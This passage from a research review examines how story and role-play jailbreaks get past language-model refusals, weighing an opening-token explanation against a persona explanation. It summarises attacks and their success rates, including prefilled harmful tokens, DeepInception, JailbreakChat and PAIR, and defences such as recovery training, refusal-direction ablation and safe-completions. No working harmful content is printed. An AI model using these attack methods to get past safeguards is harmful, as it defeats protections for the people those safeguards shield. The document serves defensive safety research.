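This shows that a persona signal can control refusal, but not that a story works through that signal. The researchers added the persona direction themselves, and removing a direction they had just added is an easier test than removing the effect of a prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan tried the harder test on Mistral-7B, using a strong persona prompt that produced harmful responses 97 percent of the time. The rate was 96 percent after removing the persona direction alone, 77 percent after strengthening refusal alone, and 5 percent after doing both. The persona direction evidently matters, since strengthening refusal works far better once that direction is removed, but the prompt must also weaken refusal in some other way. The same prompt almost never worked on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result comes from one model.

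They also found that the persona and refusal directions overlapped considerably in the running total that each layer adds to, with cosines of 0.52 to 0.76. A researcher who measures "persona" there may therefore be partly measuring refusal.

### Where in a response harm or refusal appears

A researcher could record where each response first becomes harmful and where it first refuses. This would show what happens 400 tokens into a story, which signals at the end of the prompt can't. If the opening-token explanation is right, the chance of a new refusal should be high at the start and low afterward. The persona explanation suggests this chance should rise again wherever the Assistant's voice is likely to return, such as at the end of a scene or in a note after the story.

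Common ways of scoring responses would miss much of this. Bosco and Srinivasan let the models generate only 64 tokens when they compared their method across architectures. Most of the runs by Chowdhury and colleagues stop at 256 tokens, and their judge is not allowed to guess how an unfinished answer would continue. If the smuggler started to explain his method at token 400, the story would count as harmless at either length. An older screen that Chowdhury and colleagues used for some results looks for refusal phrases only in the first 1,500 characters, so it would also miss a late refusal. Their newer instructions suit fiction better, because they tell the judge to count usable help as harmful even in a third-person narrative or after a disclaimer.

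Internal signals could show what happens between the opening and the end. *HARC* (2026) extends the harmfulness and refusal directions to the tokens of the response, on the hypothesis that a model may still register harm while generating an answer, even after the prompt has bypassed its refusal. This method could show whether the harm signal rises as the smuggler begins to explain, and whether the refusal signal rises with it. If only the harm signal rose, the model would be registering the harm without acting on it. That would rule out a simple failure to detect harm, but it would be consistent with both explanations.

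### A dangerous list outside any conversation

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text with no dialogue format, which removed both the opening and the Assistant. The text had a heading for instructions on producing a biological weapon, a first step, and the number 2. The model always changed the subject immediately instead of adding another step.

The strict form of each explanation predicts the opposite, that the model will continue the text. If the model is protected only at the start of its responses, it should continue because the text has no refusal opening and is already partway through a harmful list. If it refuses only as the Assistant, it should continue because the text contains no Assistant turn. Chat models often behave like base models outside a dialogue. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the line as part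 of a computer file and completed the file.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the list is an isolated result. In a user's message, a coin toss decides between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with a mass poisoning. The text breaks off just before the result. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing the user's words, it chose the side that leads to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and the other side 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, the model consistently favoured the side that leads to the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model was typically near 50 percent. Marks and colleagues report no comparison with the base model for the list. The base model might have changed the subject there too if the developer had filtered dangerous instructions out of the training data.

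They offer three possible explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including the words of other characters. They don't claim that the evidence shows which explanation is right.

The opening-token explanation has to be amended to allow that, for some content, training can stop a harmful text that is already under way. The model changed the subject at the first token it generated, but that doesn't explain why it stopped, because a prefilled model's next token is also the first it generates, and prefilled models often continue. The persona explanation has to be amended too, because the scruples don't belong to the Assistant alone. If they carry over to other characters, the smuggler should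 have some of them, and changing the speaker won't be enough to remove them.

Marks and colleagues limit their claim to certain kinds of extremely harmful content, so the leak may be weak elsewhere. A researcher could test this by comparing bare lists with stories across many kinds of content. If the Assistant's traits leak evenly, stories should fail wherever the model won't continue a bare list. If a story succeeded where a bare list failed, the user's instruction to write the story would be a likely reason, since a bare list contains no instruction.

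## Whether training a model to recover also protects it against stories

A developer can also test the two explanations by changing a model's training instead of its prompt. Suppose the developer trains the model to stop in the middle of a harmful answer and refuse. The first words should then matter much less, because a response that starts to comply can still end in a refusal. If stories work only by changing the first words, they should lose most of their effect too. If they work by bringing in another character, training the Assistant to stop might not change how that character behaves.

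### How recovery training works

Qi and colleagues designed a simple form of this training that uses safety recovery examples. Each example is built from a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They keep only the first *k* tokens of *h*, often stopping in mid-sentence, and continue directly with *r*. The resulting text is not coherent, and ordinary safety training contains hardly anything like it.

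The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first average runs over the safety data *D*₍H₎, a set of 256 triplets. The penalty, −log *P*, is close to zero when the model gives the refusal a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Suppose the model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.98 straight after the request, but only 0.01 after 30 tokens of a harmful answer. The penalties for that token are 0.02 and 4.6, so nearly all the training signal comes from the case where the refusal interrupts a harmful answer.

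The distribution *P*₍k₎ sets *k*, the number of harmful tokens that come before the refusal. Half the time *k* is 0, and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise *k* is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the objective never rewards the model for writing them.

The second average is over *D*₍B₎, which pairs harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with the original chat model's own answers. This discourages changes in how the model handles everyday requests. With α = 0.2, the safety data get a fifth of the total weight, and the examples that contain a harmful beginning get about a tenth of the total.

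Llama-2-7B-Chat was already aligned when this training began. Its original safety training isn't public, so the team couldn't repeat it with recovery examples added. The experiment therefore shows what such examples add to a model that already refuses plain requests.

### What changed in Llama-2-7B-Chat

The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after recovery training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other public sets of harmful requests.

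| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model lost little of its usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday instructions, its score fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Its scores for general knowledge and school mathematics changed by 0.3 points each.

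The model recovered better from long prefills when it was trained with more harmful tokens. With a training maximum of 5 tokens instead of 100, prefilling 5 tokens succeeded 3.0 percent of the time, but prefilling 40 succeeded 41.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent without the training. With a maximum of 25, the protection extended further beyond the trained range. Prefilling 160 tokens succeeded 22.7 percent of the time, about half the 47.9 percent without the training. With a maximum of 100, the same attack succeeded 6.7 percent of the time.

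These are all plain requests, and the Assistant answers every one of them. If the training had taught the Assistant to stop when it notices harm, five tokens of practice should have helped much more at the fortieth token. Whether the model recovers seems to depend on how closely a new text resembles the interrupted answers it practised on.

### What each explanation predicts for stories

The earlier formula for the two steps makes the prediction exact. Recovery training reduces harm (*H*) after a non-refusal opening (*N*) to a fraction

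$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(H \mid N, \text{plain})}{P_{\text{before}}(H \mid N, \text{plain})}.$$

In the strict version of the opening-token explanation, the framing makes no difference once the opening is fixed, so ρ is the same for a story. The harm rate for stories should fall at least as far:

$$P_{\text{after}}(H \mid \text{story}) \le \rho\,P_{\text{before}}(H \mid \text{story}).$$

The inequality allows for the possibility that the training also makes the model more likely to refuse stories at the first token. For prefilling with 40 tokens, ρ is 4.5/57.0, or about 0.08, so a story attack that worked 40 percent of the time before the training should work at most about 3 percent of the time afterwards.

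Under the persona explanation, the training helps for a different reason. Before recovery training, a compliant opening is strong evidence that the Assistant is the kind that complies. The recovery examples show an Assistant that refuses even after such an opening, so the opening becomes much weaker evidence. But the examples contain no evidence about smugglers. If the smuggler is the one speaking, he should still be willing to teach the nephew, and the rate for stories should stay much closer to 40 percent.

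A result in between, say a fall from 40 to 20 percent, would fit both explanations. Under the opening-token explanation, the fall could be only partial because the smuggler's lesson comes as dialogue after 400 tokens, while the training examples were direct answers of which the model saw at most 100 tokens. Under the persona explanation, the rate could fall because the Assistant was still writing half of the stories, or because some of its scruples had carried over to the smuggler, as they may have to Claude's continuation of the bare list.

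Optimised suffixes are among the attacks that the opening-token explanation fits best. With ρ at 0.08, their success rate on HEx-PHI should have dropped from 36.5 to about 3 percent, but it dropped only to 18.4 percent. No new character is needed to explain the shortfall, because the search may have found suffixes that weaken recovery as well as the refusal opening. So a modest effect on stories wouldn't be enough to establish the persona explanation. The effect would have to be clearly smaller than the effect on unfamiliar attacks that involve no character.

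### Tests on role-play prompts

Qi and colleagues also tried their recovery-trained model on the Jailbreak Chat prompts. The success rate fell to 0, but it had been only 4.0 percent before, and they don't report persona prompts separately. The success rate of a code-completion attack fell from 82.5 to 53.5 percent.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* comes closer to a direct test, because it starts from models that are much easier to jailbreak. Yuan and colleagues took base models and trained them on 60,000 ordinary instructions together with safety data built from 3,000 harmful requests. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training or DeRTa, adds two things to ordinary safety training. For one harmful request, the penalty is

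$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

The first term is nearly the same as in the recovery objective, except that *k* can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to predict the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. With a 300-token answer, the first term trains the model to switch to refusal at one position, and the second does so at all 300.

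Two of the attacks are especially useful here. For one of them, JailbreakChat, the team collected 50 prompts, ranked by votes, from the JailbreakChat website and paired each of 200 harmful questions with a randomly chosen prompt. The sample they print asks for two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a persona that behaves in the opposite way. A response in that form could open with an ordinary refusal and still contain a harmful answer from the persona.

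CompletingAttack removes the formatting tokens that mark the user's and the Assistant's turns and rewords the request as a statement for the model to continue. This takes away the usual sign that the Assistant is speaking. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3-70B, based on human judgments of its answers.

| Training | JailbreakChat | CompletingAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 41.0 | 95.0 |
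| With harmful prefixes | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| With both | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Training with harmful prefixes alone made little difference to JailbreakChat. Out of 200 questions, the number with harmful answers fell from 82 to 71, which could plausibly be due to chance. For CompletingAttack, it fell from 190 to 50. With the same proportional drop, JailbreakChat would have produced harmful answers to about 11 percent of questions instead of 35.5 percent.

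The persona explanation predicts that gap, but it doesn't easily explain the CompletingAttack result. Recovery carried over very well to text without an Assistant turn, which would be surprising if the habit belonged only to the Assistant. The model might still have inferred that an assistant was speaking, since a text that promises to explain something step by step sounds like one. A simpler account is that CompletingAttack closely resembles the training examples. Both put the model in the middle of a plain, harmful explanation, whereas the JailbreakChat prompts surround it with other instructions.

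Two other attacks in the same experiment support this simpler account. Harmful prefixes didn't help against the code-completion attack, whose success rate went from 86.0 to 88.0 percent, or against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to get past another model's refusal. PAIR's success rate went from 76.0 to 78.0 percent, or from 38 to 39 of 50 questions. The printed PAIR sample invents a family emergency and asks the model to begin with an agreeing phrase. Recovery should stop this kind of attack if the opening words alone determine whether the model complies. PAIR's continued success therefore counts against the strict opening-token explanation, at least if the sample is typical, but it does little to support the persona explanation because the sample gives the model no new character to play.

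Training the model to predict "sorry" at every position was far more effective, including on JailbreakChat. One likely reason is that the model got much more practice. Another is that it became more likely to refuse any request. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 18.8 percent with ordinary safety training to 64.0 percent with both additions. The team then added 200 XSTest questions to the training data and tested on the rest. Needless refusals fell to 18.0 percent, while the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8 to 13.2 percent, so a general tendency to refuse probably doesn't explain most of the protection. There is no separate JailbreakChat figure for this corrected model.

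DeRTa reduced the average success rate across six attacks from 70.6 to 8.8 percent, but this provides little evidence on whether training a model to recover protects it against role-play. For JailbreakChat, the rate fell by 39.5 points, of which harmful prefixes contributed 5.5 when the team added them first and 5.0 when it added them last.

The team also prefilled responses with a refusal followed by an offer to give the answer anyway. The trained model stayed safe on every question, so it doesn't depend on its opening when that opening is a refusal, either. This matters for role-play because models sometimes respond to persona attacks with a disclaimer and then comply.

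### A comparison with the same training data

Isolating the effect of recovery examples requires training one model on ordinary refusals and another on the same refusals placed after harmful beginnings. Xie and colleagues made this comparison on four chat models. Both versions used the same 2,000 harmful examples and 4,000 harmless ones, and the harmful beginnings were 20 to 25 tokens long. Their "Manual" attack put test requests into human-written jailbreak templates. The table gives success rates in percent.

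| Model | Templates, ordinary refusals | Templates, harmful beginnings | Prefilling, ordinary refusals | Prefilling, harmful beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.7 | 10.1 | 91.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Only Mistral-7B is informative about the templates, because they rarely worked on the other models. Before any extra training, the templates worked on Mistral 82.8 percent of the time. Training on ordinary refusals lowered that to 17.7 percent, but prefilling still worked 91.0 percent of the time. Training the model to recover from harmful beginnings almost eliminated prefilling's success, but the templates still worked 10.1 percent of the time.

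Under the strict opening-token explanation, once a response to a template has got past its opening, recovery training should stop it about as often as it stops a prefilled one. Recovery training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 91.0 to 0.6 percent, so it should have cut the templates' rate from 17.7 to about 0.1 percent. The actual rate was roughly a hundred times that. The prefilling test favours recovery training because it closely resembles the training examples, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to that alone. Human-written templates must do something that keeps working after the response has begun.

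That something could be a character or an instruction. Many popular jailbreaks tell the model to follow a fixed format or not to refuse, and the instruction stays in the context at every later token. If the instruction is responsible, Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives would explain the result without a change of speaker. Xie and colleagues don't separate templates with a persona from the rest, so we can't tell from their figures which it is.

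### Practising refusal without the refusal signal

Xie and colleagues went on to develop a method called DeepRefusal, which combines harmful beginnings with an intervention inside the model. While the model practises refusing, the training sometimes removes its refusal direction. For the activations *h* at layer *l* and token *t*, the update is

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h.$$

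Here *r̂* is the unit-length refusal direction, and *r̂r̂*ᵀ*h* is the part of the activations that lies along it. The switches *Q* and *M* are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. The removal happens only when both are 1, which is about a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. The model must then learn to refuse even when much of its usual refusal signal is missing.

With DeepRefusal, the human-written templates succeeded 1.5 percent of the time on Mistral-7B and never on the other three models. The team also tested the method's parts separately on Llama-3-8B. Removing the refusal direction without using harmful beginnings brought the templates' success rate to 0.0 percent but left prefilling's at 83.7 percent. Using harmful beginnings without the removal gave 4.5 percent for the templates and 3.0 percent for prefilling. The difference is large for prefilling but only a few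 percentage points for the templates, and the paper doesn't report separate results for Mistral, where they would have been most useful.

The pattern, if it holds up, fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play weakens the harm signal just before the response begins. Recovery examples don't recreate that state, because they keep the plain request and only add harmful text after it. Removing the refusal direction recreates it fairly well. Training with that direction removed can therefore help at the start of the response, where stories first succeed, even if the model never trains on a story. The pattern doesn't show whether a new character caused the signal to fade.

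### Rewarding a model for turning back

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated why a compliant opening is so hard to recover from. They recorded the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two apart. The probe was right more than 98 percent of the time. When they forced the responses to begin with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe to the later tokens, its accuracy fell to chance or slightly above. The team concludes that the style of the opening overwrites the model's representation of harm, and calls this "semantic representation decay".

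This result is weaker support for the opening-token explanation than it seems, because the first words may not have erased the information a later refusal would need. The team trained the probe at one position and used it at others. A model may store the same information differently once it is writing an answer, and the old probe would then fail even though nothing had been lost. Training a fresh probe at each later token would test this. The request also stays in the model's context at every step, so no single token's activations have to carry the information.

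The team's own method depends on the harm signal remaining in the model's activations. It uses a second probe, which is trained on the activations of the unmodified model to recognise a harmful request whether it stands alone or comes with a compliant opening, an optimised suffix or part of a harmful answer. If the opening had erased the harm signal, this probe could not detect it after "Sure, here is".

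The probe then supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several continuations of the same text and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Zhou and colleagues start the model from contexts that already favour harm, such as a half-finished harmful answer, which a model rarely reaches in ordinary reinforcement learning. For each new token *t*, the penalty is

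$$p_t = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g(s_t), z) - \tau\big),$$

where *s*₍t₎ is the model's internal state, *g* is the probe, *z* is the probe's reading of the original harmful request and τ is a threshold, which worked best at 0.2. The reward for a continuation is minus the sum of these penalties, plus a general score for quality. If the cosine stays at 0.7 for 100 tokens, the penalties add up to 50. If the model turns to a refusal after 10 tokens and the cosine drops below 0.2, they add up to only 5.

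The team wants the probe to register a harmful request however the response is worded, even when it begins "I cannot". But such a probe would penalise refusals as heavily as harmful answers, and the reward works only if the probe's reading drops when the model refuses. The probe's training data for harmful requests includes compliant openings and partial harmful answers but no refusals, so in practice it may detect harmful answers in progress more than harmful intent.

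This study does report results separately for a purely fictional attack, DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of imagined scenes. None of the training contexts was a story, so the results show how far the training carried over to fiction. Success rates are in percent.

| Model | DeepInception before | DeepInception after | Prefilling before | Prefilling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
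| Llama-2-7B | 8.42 | 6.47 | 27.1 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.60 | 24.49 | 51.24 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.65 | 0.00 | 25.62 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.60 | 0.71 | 11.35 | 0.00 |

In the two Qwen models, the protection carried over to stories almost completely, as the opening-token explanation predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the story attack kept more than a quarter of its original success rate, even though prefilling no longer worked at all. In Llama-2-7B, it kept about three quarters, though its success rate was low to begin with. Neither explanation predicts that the effect of the same training would differ between models.

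The Qwen results are the best evidence so far that a model can learn to resist fiction without being trained on it. They don't show that learning to recover caused the resistance. The training also included optimised suffixes, which are added to the prompt, so the models may have learned to refuse such stories from the first token. The study doesn't report where in the responses the refusals began.

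The "before" figures for DeepInception also come from earlier papers, while the team measured the "after" figures itself, so differences in judges or settings could explain part of the change. The comparison may also contain a copying error, because one rival method's rates on three attacks are identical for two different models.

### Harmless fiction and a more direct test

A fair comparison also needs harmless stories, because a model that refused every story would pass all of these tests. None of the four studies reports how often its trained model refuses harmless stories. The nearest figures are for harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, adding harmful beginnings lowered needless refusals from 39.5 to 20.0 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 51.0 to 43.0 percent in Llama-2-7B, but raised them from 33.0 to 36.0 percent in Mistral-7B and from 20.0 to 28.5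 percent in Gemma-7B. Recovery training therefore did not consistently increase needless refusals. Neither this measure nor the mathematics, coding and truthfulness tests that Zhou and colleagues ran after their training would show whether a model refuses a harmless crime novel.

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same plain requests, one with ordinary refusals and the other with recovery examples, and run both through the crossed experiment. The prompts would include harmful stories and harmless ones on the same subjects, such as one about a smuggler who teaches his nephew to tie knots. If every response began with the same neutral opening, any extra protection in the recovery-trained copy would have to come from the continuation step. The harmful part would also need to appear at the same depth in stories and in plain answers, because recovery weakens beyond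 the depth used in training.

The experimenter could then vary who stops the harmful text. In one set of training stories, the Assistant would interrupt the smuggler and decline to continue. In another, the smuggler would change his mind and send the boy home. If recovery is a habit of the Assistant, the first set should help mainly where the Assistant is likely to speak, and the second should better protect the model in other stories with willing teachers. If only the position of the refusal matters, both sets should work about equally well, provided they stop the harmful text at the same token.

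## Models that reason before answering or answer in part

Many current chat models write out their reasoning before the answer that the user sees. This reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens, so "the first few tokens" could mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. Some models also now write part of what the user asked for, rather than either answering in full or refusing. Both changes complicate an explanation that depends on the opening words of a refusal.

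### Two openings

Let *z* be the reasoning and *y* the answer. The model draws the reasoning first, and the answer then depends on it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

The first words of the reasoning, such as "The user wants a scene in which", can precede either a refusal or an answer that fulfils the request, so training that changed only those words would hardly affect safety. A later conclusion, for instance that the story is a pretext for getting a working method, matters more because it is already in the model's context when the model produces the first word of the answer.

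*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in which two questions ask for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. When the wording was neutral, o3 treated the question as a design calculation in its reasoning and supplied the figures. When the wording was slightly more pointed, o3 concluded in its reasoning that OpenAI's policy forbade an answer, and it refused in one line. This is a single pair and neither question is a story, but o3 seems to have decided to refuse before it wrote the first words of the refusal.

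If the reasoning identifies the request behind a story, then under the opening-token explanation the model should be much more likely to open with a refusal, and stories should lose most of their effect. But if the answer still opens as a story, the harmful part should follow, because little protects the later tokens.

Under the persona explanation, the outcome depends on whose voice the reasoning is in. If the Assistant is reasoning and recognises the request, it should refuse or write a harmless scene, even after a story opening. If the smuggler is already the one reasoning and is planning the nephew's lesson, recognising the request shouldn't stop him.

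The two explanations differ most clearly on answers that open as a story after the Assistant's reasoning has identified the harmful request. A harmful ending would be evidence against the persona explanation, because the Assistant was still speaking just before the answer began, and a harmless ending would be evidence against the strict opening-token explanation. The available comparisons are less specific and mostly show whether reasoning raises or lowers harm overall.

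### Reasoning models and fiction

Stories can still draw harmful answers from models that reason before answering. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful procedures in 40 short cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models to analyse the plots with a method from folklore studies. On average, 71.3 percent of the answers were harmful. The rate was 47.5 percent for Anthropic's models, 86.7 percent for Google's and about 91 percent for the Qwen and Llama families. OpenAI's five models, from the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families, all reason before answering, and their rates ranged from 35 to 57 percent.

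According to a table caption, the 71.3 percent is for the ten most successful prompts, so the average over all forty may be lower. The team predicted that the tales would work better than plain requests or ordinary fiction, but it reported a comparison only with its earlier attack, which used poems. The rates therefore don't show how much the fiction adds.

A simple persona explanation doesn't account for the attack's success, because the responses in this experiment are literary analysis, a normal task for the Assistant, and nobody asked the model to play a character. Models that refused rarely named the hidden content, and Bisconti and colleagues suspect that these models refused out of cautious habit rather than because they recognised the attack. If so, the models that complied may simply have mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one.

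Switching reasoning on and off tests its effect more directly, but the results conflict. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, the public set that disguises some of its requests as role-play. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4 to 41.4 percent in the 8B model, from 32.3 to 35.6 percent in the 14B model and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent in the 32B model.

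*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found the opposite with attacks spread over several turns. These succeeded 97 percent of the time against the standard Kimi K2 and 42 percent of the time against the thinking version. The two share an architecture, but Bisconti and colleagues list them as separate models, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. The same study notes that models often complied when asked for a scene for a political drama after resisting direct attacks, but it gives no rate.

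Reasoning could do harm by giving a model an excuse to answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) finds that harmful answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and that about a third of them mention educational purposes. The longer reasoning may be a result of answering rather than a cause, since a refusal needs little planning. But a model whose reasoning does lead it to answer in this way needs neither a new character nor first words supplied from outside.

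Familiar role-play prompts do much worse against newer commercial models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed disguises, one of them DAN-style role-play, succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 times in the same number against Fable 5. Role-play accounted for 7,826 of the attempts on each model, so even if it had produced every success, it would have worked only 1.0 percent of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent on Fable 5.

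Another attack rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, using methods that include role-play and hypotheticals. It succeeded 3.00 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.42 percent against Fable 5 and 7.63 percent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate even though, according to Anthropic, users can't switch off its reasoning, so constant reasoning did not protect it especially well. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may partly explain the higher rate.

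These rates are far below the 47.5 percent for Anthropic's models in the folktale study. The difference may be partly due to newer models and partly due to the prompts, since DAN has circulated for years, while Bisconti and colleagues wrote their stories by hand.

### A written decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* trains the model to state the conclusion of its reasoning before each reply, in one line that assesses the user's intent and another that gives its decision. In one version of the training, as long as the model also writes a reply, the reward depends only on whether that decision matches the known nature of the conversation.

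On five multi-turn test sets, this version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9 to 90.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent in Qwen3-8B. On jailbreaks written by people, Llama improved only from 38.0 to 58.5 percent. Needless refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0 to 20.4 percent in Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent in Qwen3. The main results don't separate role-play from other attacks.

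The decision mattered more than the assessment. When the team trained Llama without the decision line, its safety against human-written jailbreaks fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less. Reasoning about the user's intent may therefore help little unless the model also states a decision, which could partly explain why the results for ordinary reasoning are so mixed.

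The divergence curve, which peaks around the decision, is weaker evidence than these tests. The team measured it on replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the peak matches only the position where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own output.

In a better test, the team replaced the decision itself. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained versions safe in every case. The team then added the start of a harmful reply after the forced refusal, and a handful of prefilled tokens removed most of that safety. The trained Llama stayed safe with much longer prefills, but the trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained one. Without further training, a written decision works much like a refusal opening, in that it has a strong effect at first but is easy to override with harmful text after it.

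*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also assesses risk before answering, but without writing out any reasoning. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and sorts each request as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Harmful requests get a fixed refusal, and harmless ones go to a copy of the model that has had Qi and colleagues' recovery training. For uncertain requests, the system compares the original model's predictions with the copy's at every token, and uses the copy's preferred token when they differ too much.

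The full system cut the success rate of DeepInception, which nests a request inside imagined scenes, from 23.2 to 0 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 84.8 to 0.7 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The separate component results for Llama, in percent, are more useful here.

| Version | Prefilling, 10 tokens | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 23.0 |
| Recovery-trained copy alone | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Full system without token-by-token comparison | 35.8 | 21.9 |
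| Token-by-token comparison alone | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Full system | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Without the comparison, the system hardly helped against the stories. The classifier puts most elaborate jailbreaks in its uncertain group, so sorting them doesn't determine how to handle them.

Recovery training cut prefilling's success rate by 99 percent but DeepInception's by only 71 percent. If the story had worked only by changing the first words, its success rate should have fallen to about 0.2 percent, but it fell only to 6.6 percent. The two tests used different requests, and prefilling resembles the training examples much more closely. Still, Xie and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall with jailbreak templates on Mistral-7B, and DeepInception consists entirely of fiction.

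### Scenes without the dangerous part

Safe-completions, the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the whole answer instead of whether the model refused correctly. The model first learns from worked examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \times s,$$

where *s* is the safety of the final answer and *h* its helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. A useful alternative also counts as help. For requests about crime, the test of safety is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

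Suppose a user asks for a thriller scene in which the old smuggler builds a bomb in front of his nephew, with every part and quantity included. A model could write this instead:

> The old man laid the parts on the oilcloth and told the boy to watch his hands. The lamp burned lower. By the time the tide turned, something sat on the table that neither of them wanted to touch.

The nephew has learned the method, but the reader hasn't. With invented scores, the reward would compare the possible answers like this:

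| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with the full method | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene with a few usable details | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Scene without the method | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

Training that rewards only correct refusals can't rank the answers this way. If the developer classed the request as harmful, the harmless scene would get no reward. If the developer classed it as acceptable, the scene with the full method could get as much reward as the one without it.

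Like the stories about the quiet harbour, all three scenes could share an opening sentence, so the outcome depends entirely on the continuation step. The opening-token explanation in its original form doesn't cover this case, because the story has no refusal opening to displace.

The first-words explanation could be restated to apply to the start of the dangerous passage instead of the start of the whole response. Safety training would then mainly affect the point where the smuggler might name the first part and the model can still move the scene to harmless details, such as the lamp or the tide. Once the model had begun the method, it would tend to finish it. An experimenter could test this by prefilling the scene through the first step and measuring how often the model still turns away. If the persona explanation is right, a model narrating with the Assistant's scruples should still turn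 away, while one speaking as the smuggler should continue.

Training on whole answers might well protect more than the start of such a passage. A model that writes partial answers reaches risky points more often during training than one that refuses from the first word, and it loses reward whenever it goes too far.

OpenAI's published results concern whole answers, so they don't directly test how a story gets past a refusal. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training. Between two models that differed only in safety training, safety improved on the unclear prompts and stayed about the same on the malicious ones.

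Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI sort their results by intent and type of harm, not by whether the request was a story. Bisconti and colleagues got past GPT-5, among other models, with their folktales, so training on whole answers has not solved the problem of harmful requests written as fiction.

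Partial answers also make successes harder to count. Franco warns that a single automatic judge tends to give high scores to answers that begin compliantly, even when their content is harmless. The panel of five judges confirmed only 55.2 percent of the persuasion successes that the first scorer flagged for Opus 4.8.

### Outside tests without prefilling

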